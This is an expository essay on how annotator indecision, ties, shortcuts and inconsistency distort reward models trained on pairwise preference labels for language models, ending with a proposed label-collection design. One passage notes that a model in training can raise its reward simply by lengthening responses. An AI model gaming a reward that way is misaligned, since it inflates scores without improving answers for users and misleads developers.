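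A reward model can rank responses in the wrong order if annotators lack views on some qualities more often than on others. Suppose being fair to both sides of an argument is worth 2 points and being brief is worth 1. If 60% of annotators have no view about fairness and 10% have none about brevity, a model trained on pairs that differ in only one of these qualities will assign 0.63 points to fairness and 0.89 to brevity. If it adds these points up, it will score a brief, one-sided response above a long, fair one, although the annotators with views would choose the fair one.

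Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if annotators see some pairs as ties and pick a side at random when forced to choose, the learned reward gap is always smaller than the true one. In their model, people mostly see ties when the responses are close, so clear preferences shrink less than they do in the table. If half of all equally good pairs look like ties, a true gap of 2 is learned as 1.6 and a gap of 4 as 3.5.

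The proof depends on the coin toss, and the undecided people in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiment did not seem to choose at random.

### If they pick the longer response

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts that unmonitored annotators will give "random effort-saving annotations". But effort-saving choices need not be random. An annotator in a hurry may pick the longer response because it looks more thorough.

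Suppose two responses are equally good, nobody has a view about them, and annotators pick the longer one 70% of the time. The reward model learns a reward gap of log(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85, in favour of length, which nobody values. If only 30% of annotators have no view and still pick the longer response 70% of the time, while the rest split evenly, the longer response gets 56% of the labels and the gap is 0.24.

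Even that smaller effect can reverse a weak preference. Suppose the shorter response is truly better by 0.2 points, and 55% of annotators with a view choose it. If 30% of all annotators have no view and pick the longer response 70% of the time, the shorter one gets only 47% of all the labels and receives the lower score. If that 30% had chosen at random, the shorter response would have stayed ahead. A language model in training can lengthen almost any response, so it can easily raise its score without writing anything better.

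An annotator's habit of choosing by position on the screen does less harm than a habit of choosing by a feature of the text, such as length. If the developer shows the responses in random order, an annotator who always takes the first one, as the commuter would, adds only noise, because each response comes first half the time and his answers favour neither. Random order does not remove a bias towards longer responses, because the longer response is longer wherever it appears.

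### Swapping labels on purpose

In the same paper as the choice-blindness experiment with AI responses, Wu tested how much label error it takes to make a reward model worse. Wu used Anthropic's dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing, and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, leaving the test pairs unchanged. At each level of error, Wu trained two kinds of reward model several times, one with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with two billion.

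Wu measured the margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. A coin toss matches the original label half the time, so these figures correspond to setting about 33% and 65% of the labels by coin toss. The result for the smaller model is close to the example above, in which setting 30% of the labels by coin toss reduced a gap of 2 to 1.2.

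Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points to chance.

Random errors would be expected to have this effect, because they shrink a gap without changing its direction. Wu presents the steady accuracy as a warning, because a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the weaker signal. It is also partly reassuring, since the model still ranked most pairs as before. But accuracy can stay steady when changes in the rankings cancel out. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, although some of that difference might occur between any two training runs.

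Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on the pairs' margins. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the first swap changed the ranking of 23% of the test pairs and the second changed 40%. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs.

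People are least consistent on close pairs, so Wu's experiment raises a concern about forced choice, but it is a better guide to what happens when people share a misleading habit on those pairs than when they are merely undecided. Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the model the opposite of whatever slight preferences the original annotators had expressed. Annotators who tossed a coin would reverse only about half of them.

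To test whether a weaker reward model leads to worse responses, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from sets of different sizes, and scored the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with that original model raised the score by 0.335 points over a random pick. The gain shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared when 50% were wrong.

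The loss of benefit at 50% is unsurprising, since a model trained on random labels has learned nothing about quality. The decline at lower levels is more informative, though the judge was trained on labels from annotators who may have had no preference. Every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, gave its top response a higher score when it had more responses to pick from. Any scoring method would do this, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight, so a developer can't take a rising reward as evidence that responses are improving.

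The model trained on random labels also tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. Those labels favoured neither long nor short responses, so the tendency must have come from the reward model or its training. Annotators who pick the longer response when they have no view will strengthen it.

Wu acknowledges that both reward models were small. Developers typically use models with at least seven billion parameters. These may tolerate more errors, as the larger of the two tested did, or they may learn subtler shortcuts.

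### More labels don't always help

Randomly swapping labels imitates coin tosses well but constructed preferences poorly. If annotators toss coins, their errors average out as a developer collects more labels. But people who build a preference from what the screen makes salient, such as a confident tone or a neat list, tend to err in the same direction, so more labels give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Wu makes this point too, and adds that methods for correcting random label errors won't remove these shared errors.

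Constructed preferences can also contain information that random swaps destroy. An annotator comparing two responses may notice that one is condescending. Even if she has never thought about condescension before, she may be reporting something that would bother her in a real conversation. The developer cannot tell from the label whether she based her preference on the tone or on the number of bullet points.

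### Reward models that allow ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). In both, λ is e raised to the power of a response's score, and ν controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper's version is:

P(A wins) = λ_A ÷ (λ_A + νλ_B)

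P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B ÷ [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Davidson's is:

P(A wins) = λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) ÷ (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't detect a difference smaller than a threshold of log ν. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero, so ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Davidson's version reduces to the same model when ν is 0. Davidson wanted ties to leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged, which Rao and Kupper's version does not ensure.

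Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first version and 1 in the second, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With those values, the versions agree about equal responses but not about unequal ones:

| | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Ties when the true gap is 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Ties when the true gap is 2 | 25% | 39% |
| Ties when the true gap is 4 | 5% | 21% |
| A true gap of 2, if the developer discards ties | 2.8 | 2.0 |
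| A true gap of 2, if annotators must break ties and toss a coin | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn. If Davidson's model of ties is right, discarding ties leaves the gap unchanged, while making people break them by tossing a coin halves it. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, discarding ties exaggerates the gap and forcing a choice shrinks it. A developer can check which model fits the answers better only if respondents were allowed to choose a tie.

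During training, a labelled win pushes two scores apart and a labelled tie pulls them together. Chen and colleagues tested both labels on translation and summarisation using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Adding closely matched pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response marked as the winner, made the results worse, but marking the same pairs as ties in versions of DPO extended to handle ties did not. This supports keeping ties instead of discarding them, although no annotator had called any of these pairs a tie. For translation, the researchers chose the two versions of a sentence that an automatic quality measure scored most similarly.

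Liu and colleagues also had no ties labelled by people, so they had language models label them. On that data, training with Rao and Kupper's version of the model beat training with the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues name the shortage of human datasets with ties as the main limitation of their work. Both studies are best read as first attempts showing that the mathematics works when someone supplies the ties.

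In the later *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a Bradley-Terry model with ties to train a reward model for AI-generated video. They found that the reward model kept widening the score gap on easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, by relying on superficial flaws, so they limited how much those pairs could contribute. Allowing ties evidently does not stop a reward model from learning shortcuts on pairs with a winner.

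*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each possible rating of a response. A wide spread of likely ratings signals uncertainty, which can capture disagreement among annotators about a certain kind of response. But the training data still consist of chosen and rejected responses, some with an added quality grade, so a wide spread could mean either that the annotators had opposing views or that they had none.

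### What a tie leaves out

Annotators usually have to use the same tie button for "equally good", "I can't compare them" and "I have no view". A model with ties treats all three the same way, by pulling the scores closer together, which is right for an annotator who is indifferent.

Scoring two responses as equal is wrong when the annotator can't rank them. Suppose one response to a grieving user is more honest and the other is kinder, and the annotator can't say which matters more. If someone makes the kind response a little clearer, she still can't choose. But a reward model that has learned to score the original two equally now gives the kind response a higher score.

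The error can be much larger when an annotator has no view. Suppose she has no medical knowledge and must compare two responses, one recommending a safe dose of a medicine and the other a dangerous dose. If she presses the tie button, training pulls the dangerous answer's score towards the safe one's. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by leaving out pairs that people said they could not compare. A developer can do this only if annotators can report that they are unable to compare a pair separately from reporting a tie.

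Some recent projects record at least one kind of tie separately. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators evaluating a trained model's responses could choose "Tie" or "Both Fail". These options distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, which a score gap of zero cannot do, but the annotator who knows nothing about medicine still has no option for recording that she cannot judge.

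## Run the tests on preference labels

The damage that empty answers do to a reward model depends on how common they are. Researchers can rarely measure this frequency from a finished dataset, because developers seldom ask an annotator to judge the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that contain some repetition. In PRISM, people scored AI models' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI model would be. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points rather than the forced pairwise choices that developers mostly train on, but researchers can still use them to check whether annotators score consistently.

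Ghafouri and colleagues assume that an annotator prefers one response, prefers the other, or has no preference. If she has a preference, equivalent ways of asking should almost always produce the same answer. They take an answer that changes over time as a sign of a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order of the options as a sign of satisficing. They advise developers to leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve questions that make people construct a preference, repair tasks that cause measurement artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

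The starting idea is too strict for people who only lean one way. Most participants in the kidney studies leaned one way and still changed some of their answers on close pairs, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that an annotator had no preference.

### Counting contradictions

The first test compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

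These counts include many answers that are not contradictory. Ghafouri and colleagues found that only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. In nearly all of the others, the person had scored two different responses to the same prompt, and liking one response more than another is not inconsistent.

They also report that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs and the average gap between scores was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20%. If four-fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average about 60 points for the overall average to be 23.7. A check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. The 56% probably describes this larger set, which may consist largely of different responses to one prompt.

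The PluriHarms count of 240 has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers considered one request more harmful. The count includes about 106 cases in which annotators scored that request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Without these cases, about 17% of the scored pairs show a gap of more than 15 points that the researchers did not expect.

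### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt. In the 44 remaining cases, the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One annotator greeted a model with "Hello" and scored its reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15.

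The researchers classed both as non-attitudes, because they could see no basis for a preference that would vary so much. An annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference, since she might have found the response balanced one time and evasive the other. An annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response in which the model had only repeated the user's words. This suggests that she hadn't read the response the first time, which makes the scores a measurement artefact.

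| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

The table includes only cases where the scores differed, so 57% is not the share of all preference labels that are non-attitudes. The 25 non-attitudes could have come from 100 repeated judgements or from 10,000. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

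They treat the close link between content and category as evidence that their categories reflect real differences. But they assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they were bound to class inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

The row for value-laden content is the most relevant to value judgements, and it has only four cases, none of them a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these failures are common on the value judgements that matter most for AI. But in their PRISM results, the answers that least reflect a real preference are about small talk and facts, where a developer can discard the labels with little loss.

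Even the greeting's scores of 10 and 100 could both be sensible if it appeared beside a warmer greeting on one occasion and beside an error message on another. PRISM annotators score each turn of a whole conversation, and the filters did not require the repeats to come from different sessions or to follow the same earlier messages. It is more likely, though, that the annotator had no opinion about the greeting and put the slider anywhere.

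### The same request in other words

The rewording test used PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, so an annotator should give both versions about the same score. About 71% of the answers on these pairs were within 15 points of each other, but nearly 17% were more than 30 points apart:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
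|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 58% | 24% |

One annotator gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms". The second asks how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A person who knows nothing about reactors could mistake the second for a question about efficiency. She would then have a firm view about sabotage but fail to recognise the request as sabotage, much as someone might misread a bill's name.

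The two requests about apps may not be equivalent either. The first is about how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the second contains no such assurance. In another of the seven pairs, about self-injury, the researchers decided that a similar assurance should make a request less harmful. An annotator who applied the same principle to the requests about apps would count as inconsistent.

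Differences in the averages would affect a developer who combines many people's scores. On the app requests, people's scores moved in both directions, and the averages stayed within about a point of each other. On the reactor requests, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not remove that shift.

In the other four pairs, people scored the supposedly less harmful request more than 15 points higher 8% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. A slip with the slider would explain this, but it is hard to think of values that would. The self-injury pair is more debatable. The researchers expected people to be reassured by someone who says he wants to avoid the risks, but an annotator might reasonably worry that he is in danger himself.

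One researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs are too few to tell us much about other subjects. A supplementary survey had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores.

### Harm verdicts that flip

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here "inconsistent" has a different meaning. Nobody scored the same request twice. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

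inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

A result well below 1 means the annotator scores requests on the same theme much more alike than requests in general. But requests on the same theme can deserve different scores. The questions about Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6, while one about the personal details a school records about its pupils averaged 51. If both belong under privacy, an annotator who sees the difference will look less consistent than one who gives both 50. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in this measure, and differences between annotators for only about 11%. We would expect this pattern if some themes contain a wider range of requests than others.

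The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score across annotators was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. Part of the correlation may arise because annotators who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

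Suppose an annotator scores five mild requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the five requests in each of two severe themes 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A second annotator judges every request 40 points more harmful, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives the mild requests 40 to 80 and all ten severe ones 100. Both annotators rank the requests in the same order, except that the second gives the severe ones equal scores. Yet her average inconsistency is 0.18 and the first annotator's is 0.23, so the harsher annotator looks more consistent.

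To see how the choice of annotators changes the verdict on a request, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most scored the request above 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. If so, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

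Some of these flips would happen whichever half of the annotators was removed, since any such cut can change the result when opinion on a request is almost evenly divided. The simulation did not remove a random half for comparison. The annotators it removed were also more lenient. If they really think fewer requests are harmful, a developer who filters them out is excluding one side of a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

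The conference that published the paper lists it under a different title and with a milder abstract, in which Ghafouri and colleagues argue only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". Their evidence supports that claim much better than it supports any particular percentage.

### Carelessness and noise

Perhaps the annotators were inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But passing a check only shows that an annotator was reading at that moment, and she may have stopped by the time she scored her third greeting. Carelessness should also vary with content, since people pay less attention to dull exchanges.

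A careless answer and an answer from someone with no opinion look the same in the data. Paying annotators to slow down would reduce careless answers, but it would not help when annotators have no opinion.

Statisticians might say they can already handle all this by estimating how reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They object that a noise model would treat a missing preference, a preference that depends on the wording and a broken task as different amounts of the same thing. This objection is convincing when each annotator answers once, because no model can separate the three from a single answer.

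They add that the errors lean towards permissiveness, which ordinary noise models handle badly. This bias matters less for pairwise labels, because a lenient annotator who scores everything 13 points lower than her colleagues still puts the responses in the same order.

### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of chatbot responses written with and without personal information, includes a small retest of pairwise labels. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same responses again without seeing their earlier choices. In each of the 75 comparisons, they had originally preferred one response, and they preferred it again in 51 (68%). That included 34 of the 46 responses they had first labelled "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (59%).

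A change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so not all of the other 24 were reversals. Other conditions favoured consistency, since people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially.

With so few comparisons, the true rate could be between about 41% and 74% for slight preferences and between about 60% and 84% for strong ones. These ranges would be wider if they accounted for all the comparisons coming from just ten people. The difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, although it fits what the kidney studies found about close calls.

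As with Converse's interviews, two answers per person can't show whether everyone only leans towards one response, or whether some people have fixed preferences and the rest answer at random.

Retests also show how accurate a reward model could be. If people repeat 74% of their "much better" labels, even a model that always predicted the answer each annotator leans towards would get some of those labels wrong. Ignoring ties, its accuracy could be at most about 85% if everyone leans equally strongly, and 74% if the labels are a mixture of fixed preferences and coin tosses. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of them. It may already be near the limit, so a developer who sees such a figure should retest the annotators before blaming the model.

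### Scores against choices

Another way to test labels is to change the format. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and had people compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. If response A scores 5 and response B scores 4, people should choose A when they see the two together. The scores and choices disagreed in about 59% of 500 comparisons.

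| Scores | Choice between the two | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one response | The same response | 27.3% |
| Tied | "Equal" | 13.3% |
| Tied | One response | 27.5% |
| Favour one response | "Equal" | 17.5% |
| Favour one response | The other response | 14.2% |

In about three-quarters of the disagreements, one format produces a tie and the other a winner. Many of these need not be contradictions, because two responses can both deserve the full 7 points while one is slightly better. People gave about 80% of responses more than 4 points, and often gave the full 7.

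The two formats favoured opposite responses in 14% of comparisons (the last row), or about a third of those in which both formats produced a winner. If the scores were unrelated to the choices, that share would be about half.

Different people seem to have given the scores and made the choices, so these may not be preference reversals like those in the gambling experiments. The disagreement may be between people rather than formats. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the scores and choices in the table is 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. This comparison is rough, because the researchers may have combined several people's answers in each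 format. Combined answers should agree better than one person's do, so in that case the format may have had some effect.

Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way people would reverse their preferences. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators reward dense responses when scoring and accuracy when choosing. But in one case they describe in detail, the people who chose between the responses preferred the denser one, and those who scored it marked it down for being dense. They also found that the pairs with conflicting answers were closer in quality than the others. Both observations fit ordinary disagreement about close pairs better than a systematic effect of the format.

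The format people used to judge responses affected which training method looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They then measured how often people thought those responses beat a reference model's. When people judged by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The small reversal could easily be chance, but training on choices no longer had a large advantage.

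This is an early result, and the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model now far behind the best. Today's annotators may more often see two good responses and give both the same high score, which would increase the share of disagreements that involve ties.

Developers who replace annotators with AI models face the same problem. GPT-3.5's scores disagreed with its choices in 58% of 42,000 comparisons. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare responses that differed in where an advertisement appeared. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the models failed to change their answers to match 31% of the time on average. The most consistent model failed 24% of the time.

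### One person changing, or two people disagreeing

Most datasets can show how often annotators disagree with each other but not how often they disagree with themselves. An even split between two responses can come from very different groups of people:

| Annotators | The same person agrees with herself | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 100% | 50% |
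| Half choose A 80% of the time and half choose B 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

A developer who has one label per person sees only the last column. Many developers train on the majority's label and filter out pairs that divide annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on disagreement between annotators, for this practice. Such filtering would discard the first group's firm convictions along with the third group's random choices.

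Other researchers want to preserve the disagreement by training reward models that predict the range of people's views or adapt to each user. Ghafouri and colleagues object that these methods assume there are views to represent. The objection applies fully to the third group, because a model adapted to any of its members would be trained on random answers. It doesn't apply to the first group, where a single average would satisfy nobody. A developer could learn which group the annotators resemble by repeating even a few comparisons, but would still not know whether people who firmly disagree have different values or different ideas of what "helpful" means.

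### Why a stable average is not enough

Developers can reply that unreliable single labels don't matter if the average over many is reproducible. Ai and colleagues tested this kind of reproducibility. Annotators compared AI responses containing the same advertisement at the start, early in the answer, late in the answer or at the end, and could call a tie. The researchers used Davidson's model, which allows for ties, to calculate how popular each position was. They then split the 258 conversations into random halves, calculated the four popularity scores separately for each half, and measured how closely the two sets agreed.

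This measure, called split-half reliability, is the correlation between the halves, adjusted upwards because each half has only half the data. If the correlation is ρ, the adjusted figure is 2ρ ÷ (1 + ρ). For overall preference, the adjusted figure averaged 0.975 when the response labelled the advertisement as sponsored and 0.966 when it didn't. Ai and colleagues conclude that the combined judgements are stable enough to serve as a benchmark for AI judges.

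Stability of this kind rules out purely random answers, which would produce no lasting order among the positions, but it doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. Suppose nobody has a view about where advertisements should go. Annotators toss a coin on 70% of comparisons. On the other 30%, they stop reading at the first advertisement they reach and pick the other response. The response with the later advertisement then wins 65% of the time, and the end of the answer is the most popular position. With as many comparisons as this study had, a rough calculation puts the split-half reliability at about 0.97, even though none of the choices reflects a view about advertising.

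The shortcut appears in both halves because the same people use it in both. Ai and colleagues had 12 annotators, all students or researchers, and split the data by conversation, so each annotator's habits could affect both halves. Splitting by annotator would show whether the pattern depends on a few people, but a shortcut that everyone uses would still appear in both halves. The correlation also covers only four positions, so general agreement that the start is a bad place for an advertisement would raise it considerably.

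Annotators may share different shortcuts in different datasets, so each dataset needs its own check. A preference for longer responses, for example, would be just as reproducible, but Bansal and colleagues found that the responses their annotators chose were not longer on average than the ones they rejected.

Comparing the two versions of the study gives better evidence that the preference labels for advertising mean something. The popularity scores of the four positions add up to 1. Without a "sponsored" label, annotators liked the advertisement best late in the answer, where it scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 at the end. With the label, it scored 0.25 late in the answer and 0.36 at the end. People who always avoided the first advertisement they reached would have favoured the end in both versions, so at least some of the annotators were reacting to whether the advertisement was disclosed.

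## Design a collection that can record the absence of a judgement

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 pairwise labels on contested value questions. In one pair, a woman has asked a chatbot whether to give up her job to care for her father. Response A stresses what children owe their parents, and response B stresses her right to a life of her own. The developer wants to know which response people think is better and how often they have no judgement.

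### The answer boxes

Annotators could choose from seven answers. Four record a preference for A or B, as either much better or slightly better. The other three let annotators answer without choosing A or B. "Equally good" is for someone who, like the teacher, would be just as happy with either. "I can't compare them" is for someone who, like the violinist, can't rank the two, here because she can't weigh duty against independence. "I have no view" is for someone who has never thought about the question or doesn't know enough to judge.

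These definitions should be on the screen itself, because survey respondents often ignore links to definitions, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. They also recommend wording that a 13-year-old could read, and testing the questions on a small group first. The testers could explain in their own words why they chose an exit, which would show whether they understood how the three exits differ. A comment box would record reasons the developer hasn't thought of, such as a belief that chatbots shouldn't advise on family duties at all.

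Grading the strength of a preference helps only if training uses the grades. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), people compared two videos on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers converted a 0 into a 90% probability of preferring the first video and lowered that probability by 8 percentage points for each step up the scale, so a 10 became 10%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0 then implies a gap of about 2.2 between the videos' scores, while a 3 implies a gap of only about 0.7.

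A 5 became a probability of 50%, whether the person thought the videos equal or had no view. Separate exits keep these answers apart.

### Testing the exits

Krosnick and colleagues argued that survey respondents choose "no opinion" to avoid thinking, and tired annotators may use opt-out options the same way. Early evidence from labelling is more reassuring. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment that offered "don't know" to half of the annotators. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another study, annotators who could flag labels as uncertain did so more often for some kinds of text, and the model trained on the labels had trouble with the same kinds.

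But such a low figure could also mean that annotators with no view were reluctant to admit it, perhaps because they thought they were being paid for answers. The developer should tell annotators that an exit earns the same as any other answer, and should make sure it takes the same time. Survey respondents learn to give whichever answer avoids follow-up questions, so annotators will learn to avoid the exits if only the exits lead to a second question. To prevent this, every answer could lead to one short follow-up.

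The developer can measure the risk by using the first 2,000 labels as a split-sample trial. A random half of the annotators see all seven answers, and the other half see only the four preferences. When an annotator chooses one of the other three answers, the developer then asks which response she would pick if she had to. The developer keeps these forced picks out of training and repeats the same pairs two weeks later.

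If 15% of the 1,000 labels in the first group are exits, there will be 150 forced picks to repeat. Suppose ordinary answers match 80% of the time when repeated. The forced picks should also match about 80% of the time if the annotators who took an exit had preferences like everyone else's, but only about half the time, with a margin of error of 8 points, if they had no preferences.

A careless annotator might also make her forced picks at random, so the developer needs to check when annotators take the exits and how quickly. If the pairs come in random order but exits are twice as common in the last hour as in the first, fatigue is a better explanation than a lack of views.

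Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest reminding annotators who often answer "don't know" that the task is important. In this project, that reminder could push annotators who honestly have no preference back into inventing one. Asking people to slow down when they click too fast seems safer, and in surveys this has worked without making respondents quit.

### What 400 repeats buy

The developer can set aside some labels for asking the same annotator about the same pair again, at least two weeks later. If 80% of the answers match, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n), where n is the number of repeats:

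| Repeats | Share of the budget | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 8 points |
| 400 | 4% | 4 points |
| 1,600 | 16% | 2 points |

For most purposes 400 is enough, since halving the margin again would take another 1,200 labels.

These margins treat the repeats as independent, but some annotators are more consistent than others. Suppose matches by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. If 40 annotators repeat ten pairs each, the margin for 400 repeats grows from about 4 points to 5.4. If ten annotators repeat 40 pairs each, it grows to 8.7, so it is better to spread the repeats over many people.

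Some answers will match by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two judges choosing between two labels, who both use the first label 95% of the time. If they chose at random in that proportion, they would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. Suppose annotators in this project choose A 40% of the time, B 40%, "equally good" 10%, and each of the other two exits 5%. Random answers in those proportions would match 33.5% of the time. An observed match of 80% would be 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement: (80 − 33.5) ÷ (100 − 33.5).

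As with Converse's interviews, two answers can't separate firm views from leanings. Among people who choose A or B both times, 80% agreement could mean that 60% have fixed views and the rest choose at random, or that each person has a leaning and follows it 89% of the time. With the same 400 extra labels, the developer could instead repeat 133 comparisons three more times each, giving four answers per comparison. About 20 of them would split 2–2 in the first case and about 8 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

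Ghafouri and colleagues expect even a small set of repeats to be informative, but they do not specify how many a project needs before its data improve.

### Reversed order and new wording

Another 400 repeats could swap the positions of the two responses, and a further 400 could keep the positions but reword the woman's question. Together with the exact repeats, these checks would use 12% of the budget. They should leave different patterns:

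| How the annotator answers | Exact repeat | Reversed order | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a settled view | Same response | Same response | Same response |
| Tosses a coin | Same half the time | Same half the time | Same half the time |
| Always takes the first response | Same response | The other response | Same response |
| Goes by a word in the question | Same response | Same response | Often changes |
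| Always takes the longer response | Same response | Same response | Same response |

Real annotators' answers will be less clear-cut, so the developer should compare the match rate on each check with the rate on exact repeats. If 80% of answers match on exact repeats and 70% match when the order is reversed, the gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so at least some annotators are probably choosing by position.

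Before using a new wording, the developer should ask a separate group whether it means the same as the old one. Otherwise, respondents who give different answers because the question has changed will look inconsistent, as may have happened with the requests about reactors and apps in PluriHarms.

None of these checks can distinguish a settled view from a habit of choosing the longer response. To test for that habit, the developer could add a few empty sentences to the response an annotator rejected and show her the pair again. If she switches, length probably influenced her choice.

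### What to do with each answer

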